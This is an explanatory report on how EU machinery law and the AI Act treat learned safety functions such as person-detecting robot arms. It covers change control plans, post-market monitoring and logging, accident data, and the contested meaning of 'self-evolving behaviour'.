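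Few manufacturers use the plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. The researchers found a list of changes for 90 per cent of the plans and a testing protocol for 83 per cent, but only 72 per cent had all four elements they looked for. The researchers do not know why other manufacturers don't use the plans.

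*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documents for 34 radiology devices with such plans on a scale of 0 to 8. The average was 5, and at least one device scored 0. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or defined how much deterioration would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may be better than their summaries, but outsiders cannot check them.

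The American experience mainly supports approving updates like the one in case C. The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that change automatically, or that change differently at each hospital, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such changes. But manufacturers generally lock AI devices once they are on the market, according to *AEGIS*, so there is little experience with anything like case D. Other countries may soon add to the evidence, because an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how authorities can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

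### Software updates for cars

The rules for cars are closer to module H than to the American plans. The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 156 in 2020, and the EU applies it to new cars. It requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An approval authority or its technical service audits these procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

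For each update, the manufacturer has to identify the vehicles that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with them. The manufacturer must also record whether the update affects any system that is covered by the vehicle's type approval or needed for safe driving. If the update changes what the authority approved, the manufacturer has to apply for an extension or a new approval. The regulation therefore requires the manufacturer to prove that it can reliably tell which changes need approval, but does not approve a range of future changes.

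Makers of robot arms could copy much of the record-keeping. An identification number for the approved software lets an inspector check what a car is running, and a similar number would help a factory keep track of forty arms running three versions of the detector. If a wireless update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover a new version that installs correctly but is worse at recognising people, so a learned detector also needs pass marks like those in the American plans.

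### A plan for case C

A short plan for the robot arm's detector could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining the same network on new indoor images from the same model of camera |
| Excluded changes | A new camera, a new network design, learning on site, or any new task |
| Accuracy test | 20,000 recorded scenes that the developers never use for training, including crouching people, dark clothing and dim light |
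| Accuracy threshold | At most 8 missed people; the version assessed at sale missed 4 |
| Timing test | People walk towards a real arm, and the system must react within 0.3 seconds every time |
| Trial run | The new version runs beside the old one for two weeks without controlling the arm; if it misses a person whom the old one reports, the manufacturer stops the release |
| Installation | Only while the arm is stationary, and only if the controller recognises the version as approved |
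| Rollback | The controller keeps the previous version, and staff can restore it without a network connection |

The timing threshold works only if the arm, from the day it is sold, starts to brake at 1.92 metres. The factory therefore gives up half a metre of floor space to allow for slower versions that it may never receive.

The accuracy threshold allows more misses than the original version had because test results vary by chance. If the original's true rate is 4 misses in 20,000 scenes, a limit of 4 would reject an equally good version about 37 per cent of the time. A limit of 8 would reject it about 2 per cent of the time, but would also pass a version with twice the true miss rate about 59 per cent of the time. A larger test would separate good versions from bad ones more reliably, but would make each update more expensive.

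The manufacturer also needs a rule for when to roll back the update, such as after any confirmed report that the detector missed a person. The old version may have weaknesses that the update fixed, so the arm should run more slowly after a rollback until the manufacturer has found out why the detector failed.

For case D, the arm would have to run the plan by itself. It could prepare an adjusted detector overnight, test it on stored scenes and keep the old version if the new one fails. Fixed software would have to control the test, or the detector could in effect approve its own changes. Repeating the same test every night also weakens it, because after hundreds of attempts some poor versions will pass by luck. Section 1.2.1 would still apply to the arm under any plan, so the manufacturer would have to show that these checks prevent hazardous changes.

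### Whether a broad plan is a blank cheque

A manufacturer could write its plan so broadly that it permits almost any change. CERRE observes that how widely to define the first assessment is a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who must reassess the system later and how often. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A provider might therefore try describing them only as "retraining to improve performance".

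American regulators demand more evidence for a broader plan. A manufacturer that also wanted to retrain its detector for outdoor use would have to explain at the start how it would test the detector in rain and low sun. A plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. This approach is good as long as an independent reviewer reads the plan and can reject it.

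In Europe, the plan may get no outside review. If frozen detectors do not count as self-evolving, the manufacturer of an arm with a built-in detector can assess both the detector and the plan without a third party. Ignoring the plan also has milder consequences than in the United States, where a departure from it generally makes the device unlawful to sell. Under the Machinery Regulation, a departure means only that the change was unplanned, and the change still needs no new assessment if a software fix is enough to address the added risk. A manufacturer that assesses its own arm therefore gains little legally from writing a careful plan. Removing the third condition from Article 3(16) would change this, because every unplanned change that increased the risk would require a new assessment.

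Small changes can also add up. If each version is allowed to miss 5 per cent more people than the last, the tenth update could miss 63 per cent more than the original. The fixed limit of 8 misses in the plan above prevents this drift, as does the American practice of comparing each version with the original device. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra cost for companies.

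Even a narrow plan written in good faith can test only for problems its writers thought of. If the factory buys reflective jackets that interfere with the camera, a retrained detector can pass every test in the plan and still miss the people who wear them.

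## The view that supervision must continue after sale

Supporters of a third view want the law to require that evidence be collected while a machine is in use, and want the machine's approval to depend on that evidence as well as on assessment before sale. They argue that no assessment before sale can foresee how a learned system will cope with new surroundings. If a machine's arm stopped late for workers in reflective jackets, the workers would probably notice within days, but the Machinery Regulation does not oblige anyone to collect such observations.

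The argument applies even to the frozen detector in case B, because the factory around it replaces lamps, hires new people and stacks pallets in the camera's view.

Laboratory studies suggest that such differences matter. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested standard object detectors on photographs with artificial snow, fog, blur and noise, and their performance fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of its original level. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on new, undistorted photographs collected by the same method as a well-known test set, and their accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. Today's models are probably more robust. Neither study followed a safety function in a real factory, and long-term evidence of that kind is bound to be scarce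 while so few machines seem to use learned safety functions.

Some protective devices already depend on what people wear. The European Trade Union Institute told the European Commission's expert group in April 2025 that some workers had to wear "detectable" clothing, according to the Commission's minutes. A manufacturer cannot check at the time of sale whether a factory will enforce such a rule.

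Machines in use also produce far more evidence than a laboratory can. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 500 arms, each arm runs 4,000 hours a year, and workers approach it four times an hour. That makes 8 million approaches a year, 400 times the number of recorded scenes in the change plan for case C.

### The trade unions' forklift

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the case made by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a warehouse forklift with an AI system meant to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the driver has to brake by hand. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

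Ståhl and Romani want people to be able to trace and investigate failures, and they want proof that a system works in real working conditions. They also want responsibility to stay with the companies that design, make and deploy the technology. Keeping it there is difficult without a record, because a driver who brakes too late may be unable to show that the truck should have braked first.

The example is invented, but it points to a real problem with relying on accident reports. Because nobody was hurt, the event would not appear in accident statistics, yet the manufacturer needs to know about it before the same thing happens to a driver who reacts more slowly.

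### A safety case that changes with the evidence

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a more systematic way to use such events, in which engineers keep updating a system's safety case while the system is in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often write one, but they traditionally finish it before the system enters service. Under the proposal, they identify the assumptions they are least sure of, monitor data that could disprove those assumptions, analyse the data, and change the system or the argument if an assumption fails.

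For the arm in case B, part of such a safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Assumption at sale | Evidence from use | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hall is at least as bright as the darkest test images | Brightness of the camera images | The arm slows down until someone fixes the lighting |
| The arm comes to rest 0.4 seconds after it starts to brake | Duration of every stop | The factory has the brakes serviced |
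| People walk up at no more than 1.6 metres per second | Walking speeds measured by the camera | The manufacturer recalculates the safe distance |
| The detector misses no more than 1 approach in 100,000 | Comparison with laser scanners on twenty arms | All arms slow down while the manufacturer looks for the cause |

Brightness and braking time are easy to measure, but misses are much harder because a detector doesn't record the people it overlooks. Finding misses requires another source of information, such as a scanner, a contact sensor or the workers. The twenty arms with scanners may also be only in factories where nobody wears a reflective jacket.

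Evidence from use also comes only after people have been exposed to the risk. If nobody has tested a robot arm with reflective jackets, the first worker to wear one near it is still exposed. A safety case of this kind therefore adds to the assessment before sale but cannot replace it.

European machinery law does not require a safety case. The technical file is the closest equivalent, but no provision requires manufacturers to add to it what they later learn from machines in use.

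### The records a machine must keep

The European Union does require machines to produce some of the raw material. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains two rules on records. Section 1.1.9, which is mainly about protecting software and data against corruption, whether accidental or deliberate, adds two more:

| Record | Machines covered | Retention | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines | One year after collection | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
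| Log of interventions, and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Identity of the installed software that safe operation depends on | All machines with such software | Available at all times | No restriction stated |
| Evidence of interventions in the software and of changes to it or its configuration | All machines with software | No period stated | No restriction stated |

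These rules work best for case C. If the arm hits someone three years after an update, the log should show which version of the detector the arm was running that day.

They work less well for case D. The five-year log covers versions that someone has "uploaded", and nobody uploads a version when a detector adjusts itself overnight. The adjustment probably counts as a change to the software or its configuration under section 1.1.9, but that section does not specify how long the evidence must be kept. A manufacturer that sends one update a year may therefore have to keep a longer history than one whose detector changes every night.

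The one-year rule has an odd effect on cases A and B. The arm in case A plausibly counts as self-evolving, so its conventional, software-based scanner has to record its decisions. If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, the neural network that detects people in case B does not have to record its decisions.

The regulation also does not specify which data explain a decision, and that choice affects how much storage is needed. A detector running continuously at 30 images a second processes about 946 million images a year. Storing 100 bytes of output per image takes about 95 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Storing the images too, at 50 kilobytes each, adds about 47 terabytes.

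The saved outputs alone would show that the detector reported nobody at 10:42, but an investigator would need to see the image to find out why. Saving images only when the arm stops would not help, because the arm does not stop for a person the detector misses. A sensible compromise might be to keep the outputs for the whole year and give workers a button that saves the last few minutes of images.

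### Who may see the records

Section 1.2.1 requires the decision data and the log "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. The forklift in the trade unions' example would therefore have a record, provided it counts as self-evolving. But this section does not give the driver, the safety representative, the employer or the employer's insurer a right to see it. An accident investigator can get the data only by belonging to a competent authority or working through one.

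The regulation does not settle whether "exclusively" also bars the manufacturer from using the data for anything else. On a strict reading it does, which would be perverse, because the manufacturer could not consult its own log to find a fault that it has a legal duty to correct. It is more sensible to read the word as a limit on what the law compels the manufacturer to keep, which leaves the manufacturer free to collect the same data for other purposes if data protection law allows it.

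Some restriction makes sense because a year of camera data from a factory floor would also show who took long breaks, and trade unions are unlikely to want employers to have it. Workers need access to the data after an accident or a near miss, and a ban on using it to monitor them, but the regulation provides neither.

Section 1.1.9 allows wider access to information. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running "in an easily accessible form", and the section does not restrict this information to authorities. A safety representative could read the version number off the control panel and ask the manufacturer whether other factories have had trouble with it.

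Other laws may help a little. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates, but the user is normally the company that owns or leases the machine. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim. This would not have helped the forklift driver, because nobody was injured.

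The one-year limit is a problem even for authorities. If a detector has gradually worsened over eighteen months, the data from when it worked well may be gone by the time anyone asks for it.

### What manufacturers and authorities must do

Nobody has to look at the data while they exist. The closest thing to a monitoring duty is Article 10(4) of the regulation, which requires manufacturers to test samples of the machines they have supplied "when deemed appropriate" in view of the risks, and to keep a register of complaints "if necessary". Both phrases leave much to the manufacturer's judgement.

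The law gives manufacturers a bad incentive not to study their machines in use, because the duty to correct or recall a machine begins only when the manufacturer has reason to believe that it does not conform. A manufacturer that never looks for such reasons can go on selling machines that it might otherwise have to correct or recall.

Market surveillance authorities likewise act only once they have "sufficient reason to believe" that a product presents a risk. If the manufacturer fails to correct the machine as ordered, the authority restricts sales or has the machines withdrawn or recalled, and informs the Commission and the other member states. It must also report whether the fault lies in a harmonised standard. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and every member state must take appropriate action, so an investigation in one factory can protect workers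 across the EU.

The procedure for machines that comply but are still dangerous fits learning machines less well. The authority must require measures so that the product, "when placed on the market, no longer presents that risk". This wording suits a saw with a poorly designed guard, but a detector that has deteriorated in use may not have presented the risk when it was placed on the market. The authority can still order a recall in that case.

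In practice, authorities concentrate on more familiar machines. Their 2025 joint programme covered scissor lifts, circular saws, chainsaws and handheld lasers. In April 2026, the European Commission told the expert group that market surveillance authorities had too few resources to enforce the rules adequately. The Commission planned to propose revising the general law on market surveillance later that year.

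### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act imposes the kind of duty that supporters of this view want. The provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check whether it still complies with the Act. The data may come from the companies that use the system. The provider must describe the monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can read it before sale. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis might have caught the misleading distances that the retrained detector sent to another company's driverless truck.

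Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The provider must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

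A self-adjusting detector could defeat the purpose of that last rule even if nobody touches it. If it keeps learning the night after an accident, the version that missed the worker may no longer exist in the morning. The manufacturer of the arm in case D would have to ensure that the detector stops learning and saves its parameters as soon as any accident happens.

The forklift's near miss would not count as a serious incident, because nobody was harmed. The provider could still learn of it through the monitoring required by Article 72, if the employer passed the information on. Article 26 requires an employer that thinks a system may present a risk to stop using it and inform the provider and the authority.

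This model is not yet law for machines. In July 2026, the EU moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's annex where such obligations do not apply directly (EUROGIP, 2026). The Commission has not yet decided which of them to carry over.

### What the accident figures can show

The case for continuing supervision after sale would be much stronger if machines that learn were already injuring people in ways that assessments had missed. The available statistics cannot show whether this is happening.

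Eurostat's *Accidents at work claimed 3 367 lives in the EU in 2024* (2026) covers fatal accidents at work from every cause. ETUC's *machine injuries increase after cut safety checks* reports that accidents while operating machinery in the EU rose from 75,255 in 2014 to 80,326 in 2019, and attributes the rise to deregulation. But the reported number in Portugal rose from 4,630 to 10,372, which is more than the increase for the whole EU, so the total for the other countries fell slightly. Portugal's increase may partly reflect a change in reporting, and the figures do not separate robots from other machines.

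Robots rarely kill people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Most robots of that period ran fixed programs, so the count is a useful baseline for learning machines but not evidence about them.

To produce better data, Article 6(9) of the Machinery Regulation required member states to report by 20 July 2025, and every five years after that, on defects, accidents and serious "close calls" for each category of machine in Annex I. Four months after the deadline, nine countries had still not sent their data, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025).

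The data that did arrive are of little use for studying learning machines. The European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024) gives self-evolving safety systems their own rows in the reporting form. But the accident code it suggests for them is "Safety devices - on machines", which also covers light curtains, interlocked guards and logic units. If a robot arm strikes a worker whom its detector missed, an official may well record the arm as the cause and omit the detector. The first reports also cover only 2019 to 2023.

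CSIL, the contractor analysing the data for the Commission, found them inconsistent and short on detail. It tried to fill the gaps with labour statistics, interviews and a survey of manufacturers and notified bodies. The Commission had hoped to include accidents outside work, but the structure of the European injury database was incompatible. The study will therefore reveal little about robots in private homes.

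Article 53(3) required the Commission to report on these matters to the European Parliament and the Council by 20 July 2026. It does not appear to have published that report yet. In April, it planned to present the accident study at the next expert-group meeting, tentatively set for 22 October, three months after the deadline. So there are no official findings on learning systems, and data from 2019 to 2023 are unlikely to support any.

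The report could still be useful, because it must assess whether the member states' data are good enough. If they are not, the Commission can set a common method of collection by delegated act. A separate accident code for learned safety functions would improve the data. The form also has an optional field for the share of accidents that involved machines modified after sale, and the Commission could make this field compulsory. The next reports are due in 2030 and will cover 2024 to 2028. The regulation will have applied for just under two of those years.

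### Cost, confidentiality and too few inspectors

Machinery makers object even to the records the regulation already requires. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that section 1.1.9 and the five-year log are unclear, lack harmonised standards and would burden small firms disproportionately. It asks the Commission to postpone both requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, applies in December 2027. A few member states and a consumer association opposed a postponement when CECE raised it in November 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission did not foresee one.

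The complaint about missing standards is fair, but the strength of the complaint about cost depends on what must be recorded. A list of software versions costs almost nothing to store, whereas a year of images is expensive. Active monitoring would cost even more, since someone has to read the data. A small firm that buys its detector could pay the supplier to do the monitoring, and the supplier would learn more from it because its detectors are in many companies' machines.

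Many machines have no network connection, often because the factory wants them offline. They can still store records for a technician to collect at the yearly service. The manufacturer would then learn of a problem up to a year late, which may be acceptable for a frozen detector in a stable workplace. That delay is too long for case D, where the detector could have changed hundreds of times between services.

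Confidentiality is a harder problem, because camera images can show both workers and unreleased products. The regulation protects personal data and trade secrets, but it allows commercial secrets to be disclosed in the public interest and does not restrict authorities' warnings. For routine monitoring, the arm could send only numbers, such as how often the camera and a scanner disagreed, while the images stay in the factory in case of an accident.

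The shortage of inspectors is the best argument against relying on authorities to supervise machines in use. Inspectorates that struggle to check simple machines such as chainsaws will not be able to review the logs of neural networks. Supporters can reply that Article 72 puts most of the work on the provider, so the authority mainly needs to check that the provider does it. That still depends on companies reporting their own failures, so workers and safety representatives need a way to report near misses directly to the authority.

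Better records would also help manufacturers. At the April 2026 meeting, stakeholders wanted the accident study to separate design faults from misuse, and CECE noted that the EU's data are too limited for this. A log showing that a detector worked normally until someone hung a jacket over the camera would help the manufacturer prove that misuse, rather than a design fault, caused the accident.

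## Does a trained model that no longer learns count as self-evolving?

Evidence from use matters most when nobody outside the company has checked a machine before sale. That may be true of the robot arm in case B. Its manufacturer trained a neural network to detect people, froze it and built it into the arm. A notified body has to examine the network only if it shows "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the Machinery Regulation does not define.

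On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that keep changing in use, so it includes the detector in case D but not the one in case B. On a broad reading, it covers every safety function that comes from machine learning, including frozen ones. Most machine-learning models in use today are frozen, so the broad reading covers many more systems.

### Arguments for the narrow reading

In ordinary English, something self-evolving is still changing and does so by itself. A frozen detector changed only during training, which its developers ran before it was on the market.

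Part A of Annex I refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every trained model were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would be redundant, and courts usually assume that each term in a law has a purpose.

Two recitals support this reading. Recital 32 refers to risks that might arise "during the product's lifecycle" from an intended evolution of its behaviour. Recital 55 limits third-party assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems and exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", a phrase that seems to describe a frozen detector.

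CEMA, which represents Europe's makers of agricultural machinery, defended the narrow reading at the expert group's meeting in April 2025. According to the European Commission's minutes, CEMA argued that "self-evolving" covers only AI that continues to learn in service, and that the legislators would have written "AI" if they had meant all AI.

### Arguments for the broad reading

The testing company Intertek argued in September 2025 that it does not matter when a system learns. In its view, even a frozen network behaves in ways that emerged from training and responds to patterns that were not in its training data. Intertek's list of covered systems includes pre-trained networks and models trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Intertek attributes this reading partly to "expert interpretations" but names no expert, and it sells AI assurance services, so its opinion alone is weak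 evidence.

Recital 54 provides a better argument. The European Union explains there that self-evolving safety systems belong in Annex I because they have characteristics "such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might make harm more likely and more severe. The frozen detector in case B depends on its training images, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it missed someone. Autonomy and connectivity matter less here, since a laser scanner also stops the arm without human input, and a detector can work offline whether or not it learns.

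The four characteristics do not include change after sale, which suggests that this was not the legislators' main reason for listing these systems.

But the reasons for regulating a category do not determine what belongs to it. Legislators often regulate fewer things than their reasons would justify, for example to save companies money. And the category for which recital 54 gives reasons is still "systems with self-evolving behaviour".

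The narrow reading also leaves the two entries in Part A with very little to cover. Few products keep learning in use, and section 1.2.1's ban on hazardous changes makes it hard to lawfully sell a safety function that does. A compulsory check limited to such products would therefore protect few workers.

### Where recital 55 leaves a frozen network

Recital 55 exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving "and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A laser scanner's software meets both conditions, because a programmer wrote the rule that stops the arm when an object is inside a set zone.

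A frozen detector fits the second description badly. Programmers wrote the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but training produced the rule for what counts as a person.

If software has to fit both descriptions to be exempt, the frozen detector is not exempt. But it does not fall under Part A either, because the same recital reserves third-party assessment for systems with self-evolving behaviour. The drafters seem to have considered ordinary programs and programs that keep learning, but not the most common kind of machine learning, in which a model is trained and then frozen.

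"Incapable" is also stricter than "not learning". If the maker of the detector in case D sold it with the learning function switched off, it would behave exactly like a frozen detector, but a technician could switch the function on, so it is hard to call it incapable of learning. A manufacturer that relies on the exemption would do better to remove the learning program than to disable it in a menu.

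### From "AI systems" to "self-evolving behaviour"

The Commission did not use the phrase "self-evolving" when it explained its original 2021 proposal. Its explanatory memorandum is included in *Proposal for a regulation on machinery products* (2022), a marked-up copy of the proposal by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission wanted to add new products to the high-risk list, such as "machinery embedding AI systems, which fulfil a safety function", and did not require that the AI keep learning. One of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale, which is also a problem for frozen models.

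Parliament and the Council then negotiated a common text. The Council's representative promised in January 2023 to approve it, the European Parliament (2023) adopted it on 18 April, and it became the regulation that June. In the final list, "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" replaces the reference to AI systems.

The legislators apparently wanted a smaller category, but they may have wanted to exclude something other than frozen models. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published the same day as the machinery proposal, counted rule-based expert systems and some statistical methods as AI. The words "machine learning approaches" exclude the rule-based systems, and recital 55 excludes ordinary safety software. Both changes make sense even if nobody meant to exempt frozen models.

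The legislators may also have wanted to avoid a term whose definition was still being negotiated, since the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024. The drafting history supports the view that the final category is narrower than "AI", but it does not show whether that category includes a frozen detector.

### The Commission's test of predictability

At the April 2025 meeting, the Commission did not accept CEMA's reading. It said self-evolving behaviour was a new concept meant to take account of AI-based software. CEMA replied that even the most basic deterministic AI would then need third-party assessment if it ensured a safety function, a result CEMA considered nonsense. CEMA did think such assessment appropriate for machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can predict. The Commission confirmed that predictability is the criterion, and that if a machine's action or reaction is not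 predictable, it counts as an AI-powered safety feature.

CEMA and the Commission may not have meant the same thing by "predictable". A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same image, so in one sense it is predictable. But an engineer cannot tell from its parameters whether it will detect a worker kneeling behind a trolley. The manufacturer may know from tests that the network misses 4 people in 20,000 scenes and still not know whom it will miss next.

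The test does answer CEMA's objection about simple systems. Imagine a sensor that measures heat *h* and movement *m*, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and stops the arm whenever

0.8 × *h* + 0.5 × *m* > 3

A machine-learning program found the sensor's three numbers from examples, and the manufacturer then fixed them. The sensor needs a notified body on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, which also exempts a frozen network with ten million parameters. The predictability test distinguishes the sensor from the network, because a person can work out by hand when the sensor will stop the arm.

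This is probably better safety policy than either reading, but it is hard to find in the regulation. A system can be unpredictable without evolving, and it can also evolve quite predictably, as when a threshold rises by a fixed amount every week.

The minutes are also too imprecise to settle a detailed legal question. They record the Commission as saying that AI which is not a safety feature is outside the Machinery Regulation. That cannot be right as a general statement, because section 1.2.1 also limits what machines may learn when the learning is unrelated to a safety function.

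### What the readings mean for the four arms

The choice of reading does not affect the arm in case A, whose learning does not ensure a safety function, or the detector in case D, which changes itself.

Under the broad reading, case B would require a notified body. The special requirements for self-evolving machines in section 1.2.1 would probably apply too, since a phrase normally has the same meaning throughout a law.

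Case C begins like case B. On the narrow reading, a later update does not make the detector self-evolving, because the manufacturer makes the change, not the detector. This is less clear if the manufacturer automates the updates. Suppose a server collects images from every arm, retrains the detector each night and sends out the new version without any engineer approving it. No arm changes its own parameters, but the arrangement might still qualify as "partially" self-evolving behaviour, which Annex I includes.

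### When the detector is a separate product

The narrow reading matters less if a supplier sells the detector by itself, because point 15 in Part B of Annex I covers protective devices that detect people. Even under that reading, the supplier needs a notified body unless it follows suitable harmonised standards or common specifications.

The existing standards may not be enough, because the European Commission plans to cite them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. Under the narrow reading, a supplier could argue that a restriction on self-evolving behaviour is irrelevant to a device that does not evolve. But the standard must still cover the ordinary rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a test designed for light curtains or laser scanners does not measure how often a network overlooks a crouching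 worker.

The two readings therefore lead to different results only once a suitable standard exists. A supplier that follows the standard can then assess its own detector under the narrow reading, but still needs a notified body under the broad reading as long as the entry stays in Part A.

Under the narrow reading, a robot maker that buys its frozen detector gets one that an independent body has examined, but a robot maker that develops the same detector for its own robot arms needs no outside check. In recital 54, the European Union rejects this distinction for self-evolving systems and calls for third-party assessment whether they are sold separately or built in.

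### Which machines contain high-risk AI

The answer also affects which AI systems count as "high-risk" under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. An AI system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws the Act lists, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires third-party conformity assessment.

The classification still matters after the July 2026 changes because the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation.

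In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain Article 6(1). One of the examples of a safety component is almost identical to case B. It is a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury. The Commission does not mention whether the system keeps learning, and it makes no difference for this condition.

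The AI Act defines safety components more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, because it also includes AI whose failure endangers people, even if safety is not its purpose. The grasping program in case A could meet this definition if a bad grasp might throw a part at someone. It would still not be high-risk, because robot arms are not in Annex I to the Machinery Regulation and so do not meet the second condition.

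Whether a frozen detector built into an arm meets the second condition depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the draft does not explain. In April 2025, the Commission classed the AI in points 5 and 6 of Part A as high-risk, but left open what happens when a product needs a notified body only because its maker could not or did not apply harmonised standards. A year later, the draft goes further for products in Part B. It classes AI safety components of products in either part as high-risk, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards and does the assessment itself.

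The result can depend on the machine in which the manufacturer installs the detector:

| AI system | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned grasping program (case A) | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Frozen detector sold separately | High-risk | High-risk |
| Frozen detector built into a robot arm | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Frozen detector built into a woodworking saw from Part B | High-risk | High-risk |
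| Detector that learns on site (case D) | High-risk | High-risk |

The Commission's treatment of Part B is open to challenge. Article 6(1) refers to products that are "required to undergo" third-party assessment, and a saw maker that follows the right standards does not have to. The Commission answers that compulsory standards provide equivalent scrutiny, and that a manufacturer should not be able to change a product's risk class by choosing a procedure. It relies on a recital in the new toy safety law that applies this logic to toys, but the Machinery Regulation has no such recital.

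The European Commission's accompanying chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It does not appear to have adopted it yet.

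### Waiting for the Commission's guide

An official answer is most likely to appear in the guide to the Machinery Regulation. At the April 2025 meeting, EGMF, which represents makers of garden machinery, asked the Commission to put its interpretation in writing, and the Commission replied that it might do so in the guide.

The work has taken longer than planned. In November 2025, a 41-member subgroup was responsible for AI in safety functions, and three drafting teams were to deliver texts by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By April, the members disagreed so much that the subgroup's leader had written a base text for them to comment on. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group scheduled meetings in June and July to prepare a final draft. IBF Solutions reports that the draft still lacked full approval in October, although the Commission's target for the complete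 guide remained the fourth quarter of 2026.

Industry associations have complained about the uncertainty more than they have argued for a particular definition. Four of them, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment, jointly asked to postpone the AI provisions, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They argued that the unclear wording of points 5 and 6 makes it hard to choose a software design. In November 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that machines with AI as a safety function are high-risk for good reason and need a notified body. It did not distinguish between frozen and learning systems. In early 2026, the associations dropped their request on AI without giving a reason, but kept a similar request on cybersecurity.

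A speaker from Pilz, which makes safety technology, told the expert group that it was good practice to let notified bodies, the outside assessors, share in the decision.

The notified bodies have agreed on how to handle points 5 and 6, but not on what "self-evolving" means. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) concludes that a machinery body can assess these systems without full designation under the AI Act if it meets some of that Act's conditions for notified bodies. The sheets do not cover whether a frozen detector needs a certificate at all, and two bodies could give a manufacturer different answers.

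A manufacturer that wants to sell the arm in case B on 20 January 2027 may therefore have to choose a reading itself. For most manufacturers, paying for a certificate is the safer choice. If the narrow reading turns out to be correct, the manufacturer has lost some time and money. But if it assesses the detector alone and a court later adopts the broad reading, every arm it has sold lacks a compulsory assessment, and authorities can order it to fix this or withdraw the arms from the market.

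## Can tests show that a learned safety function is reliable enough?

A manufacturer that pays for a certificate still has to convince the notified body that its detector works. For the protective stop in case B, the default target is performance level d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers have an established way to show that a laser scanner meets this target, but no agreed way to show that a neural network does.

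### How engineers rate a conventional stop

Machine builders normally use either ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by performance level, or IEC 62061, which grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 2 has the same failure limit as performance level d, and SIL 1 spans levels b and c.

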